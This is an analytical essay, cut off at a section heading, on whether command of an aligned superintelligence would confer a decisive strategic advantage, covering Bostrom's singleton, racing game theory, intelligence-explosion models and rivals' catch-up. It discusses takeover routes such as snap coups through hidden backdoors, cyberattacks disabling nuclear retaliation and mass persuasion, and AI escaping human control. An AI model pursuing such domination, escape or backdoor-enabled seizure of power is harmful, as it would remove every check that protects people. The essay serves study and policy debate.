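# Would command of an aligned superintelligence give its controller an unchecked decisive advantage?

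## What is claimed, and what rests on it?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI), consisting of one or more systems, that is far more capable than humans at practically every strategically important cognitive task. Most writing about its dangers concerns loss of control, the possibility that it would pursue goals its makers did not intend. A separate argument assumes that engineers solve that problem. Even if a superintelligence faithfully followed instructions, someone would still have to give them, and that person, company or government might gain enough power to dominate everyone else, with no rival, court or electorate able to interfere. One argument for permanently banning superintelligence starts from this possibility.

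The argument's strength depends largely on the prediction that a superintelligence would give its controller decisive power. Some people who want to prohibit superintelligence make that prediction, and so do some who want their own country to build it first. Others doubt it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, collect several of the doubts: brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production, countermeasures may protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker, and spies may erase any lead.

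### Superintelligence, alignment and decisive advantage

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable a system must be. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the term for a system that "vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks". A press release from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, uses a weaker definition, which requires only that the system outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). A system that was only slightly better than the best human experts at most cognitive tasks would meet the weaker definition, and it is far from obvious that such a system would let one country disarm another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists how intelligent a system must be to provide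 a decisive advantage among its open questions.

In this argument, an AI system is aligned when it reliably does what its controller intends. The controller is the person, group, company or state whose instructions the system follows, and those instructions need not be good. Many writers instead call a system aligned when it has good values of its own. Such a system might limit its controller by refusing a wicked order, whereas a merely obedient one would not.

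The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the central term, "decisive strategic advantage", in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition as "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". The definition concerns capacity, so a controller could hold such an advantage and never use it. The advantage is also relative to the opposition at the time. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough now. The entry adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction. A nuclear-armed state can already wreck its enemies without being able to govern them. *Scenarios and branch points* tightens the definition to having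 "effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents". Under that definition, a leader would have no decisive advantage if even one rival had a dependable way of hurting it.

Bostrom was chiefly concerned with machines that act for themselves. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his book, reconstructs his case as a series of propositions. The first is that a system that is sufficiently intelligent relative to others will gain a decisive strategic advantage and determine the fate of the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks that many of the factors that keep people from exploiting a decisive advantage, such as reluctance to stake everything on one gamble, would not apply to an artificial system. They might well apply to a person in command of one. But a restraint that the controller can drop at will is hardly a check,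 since "unchecked" here means that rival states, rival companies, law, institutions and people's refusal to cooperate do not effectively limit the controller.

A controller with a decisive advantage might build a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. Rendall and colleagues describe the change to such an order as a move from anarchy (in international relations, a world with no authority above states) to hierarchy. A singleton need not be a tyranny, and Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, but he worried about what happens when one goes bad. In a divided world, other states can overtake or invade a badly run state, its people can leave, foreign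 technology can spread into it, and its reformers can point to more successful neighbours. A bad world-wide singleton would face none of these correctives, and Bostrom thought that with good enough surveillance it might last for ever.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the power-concentration case for a permanent ban runs as follows.

1. Alignment works, so some person or group commands the superintelligence.
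2. Command of it confers a decisive strategic advantage.
3. No check on the controller survives, abroad or at home.
4. No person, company or government can be trusted with unchecked power on that scale.
5. Therefore nobody should ever build a superintelligence.

This is a reconstruction. Its premises come from different people, and several of them would reject the conclusion.

Some prominent advocates of stopping superintelligence reject the assumption that alignment works. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), writes that companies and governments are chasing power on the theory that intelligence equals power, and that they are mistaken because superintelligence "cannot be reliably controlled by any human institution". An opinion article in Scientific American, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, also denies that the control problem has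 any solution. If they are right, there will be no controller, and the question of how much power a controller would have does not arise. The two cases for prohibition, that nobody could control superintelligence and that its controller would have too much power, therefore make opposite assumptions about the technology. Someone unsure about alignment can still use both, by arguing that either nobody will command the system or somebody will, and that each outcome is intolerable.

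Much of the support for the claim that command confers a decisive advantage comes from people who want their own side to build superintelligence first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), which sorts experts' published statements into camps, is the best guide to their views. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else and to keep the AI under control. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely share those expectations about AI's power and speed but think humanity will lose control. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without upsetting the existing geopolitical order, and in particular without yielding any military technology that lets one actor defeat all the others. Some of them still fear extreme concentrations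 of wealth and power, so that fear does not depend on expecting one actor to dominate the world.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the dominance camp's sources. He wrote in 2024 that whoever controls superintelligence will "quite possibly" have the power to seize control from forces that lack it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has hoped that democracies could turn superior AI into "a durable advantage". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. It distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue adversaries widely while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, from a "strategic monopoly", in which the state would also overturn the nuclear balance and control its rivals' fate. Only a strategic monopoly is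 a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense.

All of this is forecast and analogy. The sources that Amadori and colleagues cite for the dominance doctrine also overlap heavily. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and *Superintelligence Strategy* appear repeatedly, so the claim has less independent support than the number of sources suggests. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, some participants had already objected to the Conquistador comparison on the grounds that disease and large numbers of local allies contributed much to the Spaniards' success. Daniel Kokotajlo replied some years later that an AI could find human allies too. That is a fair reply, but victory would then depend on other people's choices, which weapons alone do not determine.

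Amadori and colleagues quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on whether anyone could be trusted with such power. He wrote that a few people controlling superhuman AIs would gain "a level of power never before seen in human history", which would contradict the principle of democracy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a different reason for distrust, which does not depend on bad intentions. If people had trained AI systems in the 1960s, the systems would have absorbed the moral defects of that decade, and many people then would have seen no problem. A well-meaning controller with nobody to contradict it could entrench its own errors in the same way.

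### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman give the most developed account of how one state's lead turns into the power of a few people. They argue against the proposal for a Manhattan Project-style US race to superintelligence by accepting its supporters' assumptions and working out what else follows. Those assumptions are that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a "decisive military advantage" over states without it, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

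In their account, a new system must meet two conditions to give a military advantage of this kind. It must bring an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, because with gradual progress other states could run their own projects and keep rough parity, or see the result coming and intervene. It must also undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

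If both premises hold, three dangers follow. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was completed. They would have less need to attack if they could steal its results, but then the leader would lose its lead. The rapid leap in capability would also leave little time to develop methods of controlling the system. If it could be controlled anyway, the few people who ran it, whether in a company, at the head of the project or in a security agency, could overpower everyone else in their own country, for example in a coup. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any institution could then constrain these people, and write that the best remaining outcome might be "enlightened despotism".

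Katzke and Futerman conclude that rival states should both hold back. They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate provided the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, two states that both hold back get 10 each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by matching its rival, so restraint depends on whether each side can verify what the other is doing. The paper is good evidence that anyone who believes in decisive advantage ought to worry about domestic tyranny as well as foreign conquest. Katzke and Futerman say they assume the advantage rather than argue for it, so the paper is not evidence that it would materialise.

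### "Never" and "not yet"

People can want to stop superintelligence without wanting to stop it permanently. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, issued in October 2025 and since signed more than 71,000 times, calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

Signatories and observers have described the statement differently. In the press release, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said experts want to ban superintelligence. Bengio spoke of how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", and the actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far". The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter reported the statement as a moratorium,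 and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, headed his commentary *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. In a poll the institute released alongside the statement, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not go ahead until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closer to "never". In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for treaties that bar governments as well as companies from building superintelligence, "at least in anything like today's world", because they consider the technology lethal. They also respond to the objection that a ban would itself concentrate power. They argue that governments already forbid dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that a ban today could work by controlling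 specialised chips and large supplies of electricity, with little intrusion into ordinary life.

Scientists would meet the institute's first condition by declaring superintelligence safe and controllable once alignment works. According to the power-concentration argument for a permanent ban, that is when the controller's power becomes the problem. The word "controllably" doesn't specify who would be in control. Bengio's version in the press release is stricter, since he wants systems incapable of harming people through misalignment *or* malicious use, and such a system would disobey some of its controller's orders. Requiring public buy-in might also keep a prohibition in force if voters distrusted the controller. An advocate of "never" has to argue that no such arrangement could ever be good enough, even a system under joint international command, which is much harder than showing that nobody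 is ready now.

### From a lead to domination

The claims that command gives a decisive advantage and that no check survives are too large to test all at once. A controller who is ahead in AI would have to do several things to dominate the world, and each can fail separately.

To gain a decisive advantage, the controller must first get far enough ahead of its rivals. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect AI to take over AI research, with better systems building still better ones, so that even a small initial lead grows faster and faster. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) sets out the opposing view that reaching superintelligence first is not the same as having a decisive advantage, since a rival system only slightly less intelligent might be able to resist.

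The controller must then keep its lead long enough to use it. Katzke and Futerman point out that the original Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, and that a thief could cheaply close a technological gap by copying a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up.

The claim also assumes that the controller can turn the system's intelligence into power. Amadori and colleagues list the routes that adherents of dominance have in mind, including new weapons of mass destruction, swarms of autonomous drones, cyberattacks that disable retaliation, and automated industry that multiplies production. Most of these need factories, materials and time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of less violent or nonviolent routes, such as extraordinarily effective persuasion, or an economic lead that a developer gains from AI workers and converts into stable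 control.

The claim also assumes that other states would fail to stop the controller. Nuclear powers could retaliate after an attack, or strike early while the superintelligence project was still vulnerable. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to find submarines and mobile launchers or to build a leak-proof missile defence. They are unsure that anyone can judge, and suggest that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. That uncertainty is a reason for modesty about both domination and deterrence.

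Last, the controller must escape the limits its own society imposes through the law, the other branches of government, and the soldiers, engineers and officials whose cooperation the controller still needs.

If a controller had an 80% chance of managing each of the five tasks, and the chances were independent, it would have about a one-in-three chance of managing all of them (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But the chances are certainly not independent. A larger or longer-lasting lead in intelligence would make every task easier, so much of the disagreement about the later tasks comes from disagreement about the size and duration of the lead. A controller may also be able to avoid a task. For example, mass persuasion, if it worked well enough, could make it unnecessary to defeat an army.

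### Power over other countries and power over one's own

The foreign and domestic contests need separate treatment because different things restrain the controller in each. A foreign government can use nuclear weapons to deter the controller, but a parliament cannot use them against its own executive. Courts and elections may bind a president without protecting the people of another country. The American atomic monopoly after 1945 shows how much the two contests can differ. When Grace's reading group debated whether the United States could have used its few bombs to dominate the world, one participant doubted it because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of vast territory and most of its manufacturing. Grace thought the country could plausibly have done it, but that any small group involved in the project would have found it hard.

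A controller could also gain power over its own state without gaining a decisive advantage over others. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system subverts the political and military authorities of their own state, perhaps through a hidden backdoor planted by an engineer or a cyberattack. A faction that took over one country this way might still face several others with intact nuclear arsenals. A company would probably have to deal with its own government before it could threaten any other.

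Katzke and Futerman infer that a system strong enough to overpower other states' armies would also be strong enough to overpower its own state's institutions. The inference is sound only if a small group commands the system. If the system needed the approval of several independent branches of government before it acted, or would not obey an unconstitutional order, the state could have a decisive advantage over its rivals without any faction inside it having one over the rest. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this possibility, which they compare to wanting soldiers to refuse illegal orders. They say a superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, and they doubt that anyone could arrange this in haste and in secret during a race.

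Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires the ability to prevent threats, whether "internal or external". A ruler who had subdued every foreign rival but could still lose an election would therefore not be one, and neither would a dictator whose neighbours could still fight back.

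## How large a lead would be decisive, and could a small lead grow into one?

The capability of the leader's system and the size of its lead are separate quantities, and arguments for decisive advantage often cover only the capability.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, draw the distinction with numbered levels of AI capability. People who want their country to race seem to imagine some level N at which AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone with weaker AI, including a rival at level N − 1. That would be an absolute threshold, and whoever reached it first would win, however narrow the lead. But progress may be smoother, and a leader at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The threshold would then be relative, and the leader would need a wide lead as well as a powerful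 system.

Chess ratings measure a relative advantage. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 90%, and one rated 50 points above can expect about 57%, whether they are club players or grandmasters. A perfect missile defence would be closer to an absolute threshold. If building one required level 20, a leader at that level could build it and a rival at level 19 could not. But the leader would be alone above the threshold only until the rival also reached level 20, so a country with a four-month lead would have four months to design, build and exploit the defence.

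Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that a lead would have to be large to be decisive. They cite Ding and Dafoe (2023), who concluded from the history of general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly, since military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it an open question whether anyone could gain a large enough lead.

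Bostrom's answer in *Superintelligence* depends on how the leading project's head start over the next project compares with the length of the takeoff, the time a project needs to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A four-month lead, for example, is longer than a three-month takeoff but only a ninth as long as a three-year one. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the projects are months apart, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts many years, several projects will go through it at the same time, and perhaps none will ever be far ahead.

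### The argument from the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a decisive lead is possible even in a slow takeoff, which Bostrom's comparison seems to rule out. For the sake of argument, he accepted a forecast he attributed to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but moves 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects sharing in continuous progress.

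Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He guessed that if the two were rated like chess players, Germany in 1939 would have scored about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, he argued, a three-year lead should be enough once progress runs 10 times faster, and a 0.3-year lead once it runs 100 times faster. Technology companies often have leads of that size. A secretive company with patient investors might keep one for a few years, because spying would not speed up as much as research would. Even with what it learned by spying on the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more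 years to make its first bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would be able to take a decisive advantage, given this kind of takeoff, at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo's historical premise is shaky, and he wrote that he was no historian. An army with a 30-year technological lead can win battles without being able to rule. In 2001 American forces quickly defeated the Taliban, whose heavy weapons came largely from a war that had ended in 1989, but by 2021 the Taliban were back in power. Kokotajlo also made an arithmetic error when he equated a one-year lead that had shrunk to six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and it reaches his 30-year mark only when the speedup is at least 60 times.

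Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. If a company has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a month, the rival is nine months behind. Once everyone is innovating ten times faster, the rival gains 100 ideas a month, so the same 90 ideas put it less than a month behind. The leader would have to hoard ten times as many ideas to stay nine months ahead.

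Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the distance between the cars grows but the gap in time remains three seconds. With an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the first car is 13.5 metres ahead when the second sets off and 76.5 metres ahead seven seconds later. In a slow takeoff, however, the leader would probably get most of its new ideas from the rest of the world. If 90% of them came from public discoveries, it would be as though a strong wind supplied 90% of the first car's acceleration while blowing equally on the car behind. The lead in distance would grow slightly, but the lead in time would shrink dramatically. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year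 one during the twentieth century.

Faster progress increases a leader's advantage only if the leader's own research speeds up more than its rivals' ability to follow. For example, a four-month lead grows to 40 months of ordinary progress if progress runs at ten times its normal speed and the follower stays four months behind. If copying and rediscovery also run ten times faster, the follower needs only about 12 days to close the gap, and the lead is still four months of ordinary progress.

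A commenter on the review argued that secrets should become easier to hoard as research accelerates, because spying and leaking depend on people and institutions, which change slowly. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but could not tell whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. Christiano had accepted that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a company need not fight its government, because better technology might help it capture the government through lobbying and activism.

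### How an intelligence explosion would work

The slow takeoff leaves out the main process behind predictions of dominance. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine better than any human at all such work could therefore design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The term now commonly refers to a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. The loop might not keep accelerating, because each improvement could make the next one harder to find.

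Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned this into a model. They consider a company that has fully automated its AI research and has a fixed stock of computer chips, so that only its software can improve. Call the quality of the software S. Its rate of improvement is

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

where a is a constant and R is research effort, which combines cognitive labour with computing power for experiments. The exponent λ allows for researchers getting in one another's way, so that twice the effort yields less than twice the progress. The exponent β captures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. Since AI now does the research, the amount of labour rises in proportion to S. Another exponent, α, measures how much extra labour adds to research effort while computing power stays the same, which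 makes R proportional to S^α.

Substituting for R shows that each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden define the returns to research as r = λα/β. If r is greater than 1, λα is larger than β, so the multiplier is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer and the explosion dies out.

Less formally, r is the number of times software quality doubles when the cognitive labour that goes into it doubles. If r is greater than 1, doubling the labour more than doubles the software's quality. Because the software is also the workforce, the workforce more than doubles too, which more than offsets the growing difficulty of the next improvement.

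Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r is 1.2, just above the threshold of 1 at which doublings start to speed up. If λα is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, each doubling then takes about 94% as long as the one before. It takes 12 doublings, a 4,096-fold improvement, for the doubling time to halve. But the total time is finite because each doubling is shorter by the same proportion. If the first takes a month, infinitely many would take about 18 months. Their range for r runs from 0.4, where each doubling takes 68% longer than the last, to 3.6, where each takes 78% as long.

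This accelerating growth is called superexponential because its growth rate keeps rising. The simplest mathematical example is a capability proportional to 1/(T−t), where t is the present and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. No real system would become infinitely capable, but the curve may fit well for a while before T, and it shows how a short lead can become a large advantage. If a follower on the same curve is always four months behind, it is 16 months from T when the leader is 12 months away, so the leader is 16/12, or 1.33, times as capable. The leader is twice as capable as the follower when it is four months from T, and five times as capable when it is one month away.

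The same four-month lead gives a different advantage under other growth curves. If capability grows at a constant rate, tripling every year, the leader is always 1.44 times as capable. If growth is slower than exponential, the ratio falls towards 1 even while the absolute gap widens. For example, if capability is proportional to the square of elapsed time, the ratio is 2.25 when the leader has been going for 12 months and 1.23 at 40 months.

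The lead stays the same length in time in all of these examples. The follower reaches every level exactly four months after the leader, just as the second car passes every signpost three seconds after the first. A runaway loop makes each month of lead worth more, but only while the follower isn't copying the leader or catching up in some other way.

A difference in speed, however, does lengthen the lead. Suppose two projects have equally capable systems today, but one has half the resources and so improves half as fast at any given capability. On the 1/(T−t) curve, if the better-resourced project is 12 months from its T, the other is 24 months from its own, so the leader gains a year's lead without a head start. More computing power could therefore do more to widen a controller's lead than starting a few months before its rivals.

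### What a ceiling does to the lead

Software can't improve for ever. Davidson and Houlden represent this by lowering r a little with every doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling. They place the ceiling at between a million and ten million billion times the efficiency of the software that first automates AI research (6 to 16 orders of magnitude). They admit that this range involves a fair amount of guesswork.

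If capability has a ceiling, the leader stops there while the follower keeps improving. Suppose capability follows the 1/(T−t) curve and the leader reaches the ceiling one month before T, when it is five times as capable as the follower. Two months later it is three times as capable, and two months after that the follower has caught up. Counting the time before it reached the ceiling, the leader is more than twice as capable for about six months. A real system would slow down gradually, so these figures are approximate. The leader loses its superiority unless it uses that time to do something lasting, such as disabling the rival project.

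This assumes that both projects have the same ceiling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists many things that might halt an explosion, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, and available training data. Some of these could differ between projects. A leader with better chips or richer data might level off higher and stay ahead, or a rival that started later with a better design might overtake it.

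Davidson and Houlden also estimated how much progress would fit into a short lead. They started from AI that could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking at 30 times human speed, and assumed that the company never paused for safety or legal checks. They assigned ranges to the uncertain quantities and ran many simulations. In about 60% of them, the company made at least three years' worth of AI progress, at the recent pace, within a year, and in about 40% it did so within four months. For ten years' worth of progress, the figures were about 20% within a year and 10% within four months.

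If a company has a four-month lead and its follower goes through the same process without copying anything, the gap between them at any moment equals the progress the leader made in the previous four months. The four-month estimates therefore imply about a 40% chance that the leader will at some point be at least three years of AI progress ahead, and about a 10% chance that it will be ten years ahead. Three years separated GPT-2, a 2019 language model that wrote passable paragraphs, from ChatGPT.

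Much of this comes from the initial jump in speed. Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that automating research would immediately make software progress eight times faster. They attribute half of all recent AI progress to software, so this speedup alone would bring four years of overall progress in a year. Even if the feedback loop only sustained that speed, a four-month lead could amount to more than a year of progress at the old pace.

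It is hard to say whether a lead of three or even ten years of AI progress would be decisive. Davidson and Houlden think that making 30 years of AI progress in one year would require either a major change in how AI works or improvements far beyond their estimated ceiling. That doesn't rule out Kokotajlo's 30-year lead, because he was counting years of general technological progress, including ships, aircraft and factories. Nobody knows how much general progress a year of AI progress would produce. Davidson and Houlden cite a rough estimate that six years of AI progress could turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times faster. Such a workforce might do decades' worth of weapons research in a few months, or it might spend those months waiting for test results.

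### Does the loop have to run away?

The case for r being greater than 1 comes largely from a few related papers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how quickly AI algorithms have improved as companies put more research into them, and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They also found possible workarounds for two obstacles: training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing an idea often takes a lot of computing power. Davidson and Houlden built on that paper, and both papers draw heavily on the same earlier estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

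Others expect much smaller gains. Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing in 2025, doubted that such an explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain from algorithmic progress, far short of the millionfold gain at the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the idea of such an explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite both his analysis and a rejoinder by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), but don't take a side. They treat how soon each jump in capability would become smaller than the last as a key uncertainty.

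Ord raises a more basic difficulty. A curve such as 1/(T−t) treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations can occur before any given date, so capability stays finite however much each generation improves on the last.

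To approach infinity by a fixed date, a project would have to complete infinitely many rounds in a finite time, which requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord illustrates this with a scenario that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI doubles the speed of computers in two years, the faster AI manages the next doubling in one year, the next takes six months, and so on, for a total of four years. If the generation times were instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their sum would grow without limit, and the project would never complete infinitely many rounds.

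Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to fall arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process takes decades, and designing a better training method takes months. An AI can rewrite the program that manages its own work in seconds, but the gains would probably soon run out if the model itself did not change. He therefore expects progress to start at the pace of human research, then speed up superexponentially as machines shorten each generation. Once generations can get no shorter, progress may settle into very fast but steady exponential growth before it finally levels off.

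Under exponential growth, the leader's advantage is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time, so the same lag gives a larger advantage when capability doubles faster. Suppose that capability doubles every 12 months under human research and every month at machine speed. A leader four months ahead is 1.26 times as capable as the follower while humans do the research. The ratio climbs to 16 as research accelerates, stays there during steady growth at machine speed, and falls back to 1 when both projects reach the same plateau. A short lead can therefore become a large one even if capability never approaches infinity, but it doesn't keep growing.

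The generation time also shows how many improved systems the leader can build before the follower catches up. A four-month lead is less than one generation if a round takes six months, but about 17 generations if a round takes a week. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would help outsiders judge whether a small lead is about to become a large one.

He also warns that all such ratios depend on how one measures capability. Chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in rating points but exponentially in their odds of winning. Both descriptions are correct. Similarly, a leader who is five times as capable on one scale may be a fixed number of points ahead on another. To learn how much a ratio of 5 matters, one would have to see its effect on a contest, such as whether one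 side's cyberattacks get past the other's defences.

Even if AI only made AI research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, Ord notes that it would bring a decade of progress every year. He also shows that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth will run away, because strong returns later can make up for weak returns now, and vice versa. Observing r above 1 for a year would be evidence for an explosion but wouldn't prove that one was under way.

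### What the evidence from 2026 shows

AI companies now use their own systems heavily in research, so some of these quantities can be roughly measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) tries to determine whether the acceleration of AI progress had already become self-sustaining. It defines an acceleration as self-sustaining if AI can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power.

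Their test multiplies three numbers: the return to research (how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort), how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much capability rises when algorithms improve. If the product is greater than 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration. The product plays the same mathematical role as r in Davidson and Houlden's model, but r describes research after full automation, and the product describes research that humans and AI do together.

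Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They estimate the return to research at about 1, because earlier studies found that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each grown about threefold a year. They estimate the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 only if each point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

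To see whether it does, they compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported in the technical document for Claude Mythos Preview that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which makes the product a little under 0.6. The gain would have had to be about ninefold for the loop to have been self-sustaining over that period.

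This is the most direct evidence that the runaway phase had not begun, but it depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from people's estimates of their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would lower the gain per point to about 4%. On the other hand, a recent study that the paper reviews estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that number in the same formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which a 9% gain would pass. But research effort has probably been growing faster lately too, which would raise the threshold again.

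Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues believe that AI's contribution is increasing, so the latest models may add more per point than the 16-point average. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, the models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The companies produced these figures themselves, and OpenAI's figure measures how much it uses AI rather than how much it benefits.

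Shortages of other inputs could keep the loop from running away even if AI became excellent at part of the work. Suppose that training a system requires two processes with equal computing costs, and that AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the cost of that process to zero would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress is rapid until it is limited by something AI can't yet improve, which might be human judgement, high-quality data or computing power for experiments.

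Computing power may also limit how much a leader gains from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that many past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the amount of computing power used for training. A leader that had automated its research would then soon have better algorithms than it could use, and a follower with more chips might overtake it after rediscovering or copying only some of them. Cunningham and colleagues note a possible explanation that is less limiting, which is that researchers looked for algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have ever more computing power.

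Even a self-sustaining loop might not improve the abilities that a controller would need for domination. Automated research needs only AI that is good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, rapid acceleration is more likely on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Progress might remain slow on messier tasks. But they warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in power. A leader years ahead in programming and only months ahead in everything else would have its greatest advantage in cyberattack and cyberdefence, and a much smaller one in commanding an army or persuading a population.

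## How quickly do rivals catch up?

In 2026, rivals typically took three to eight months to match a publicly released AI model. Much of what the leading developer knew reached them through its papers, products and former staff. A controller seeking a decisive advantage would need to stop that flow or move too fast for it to help them.

### How far behind the followers are

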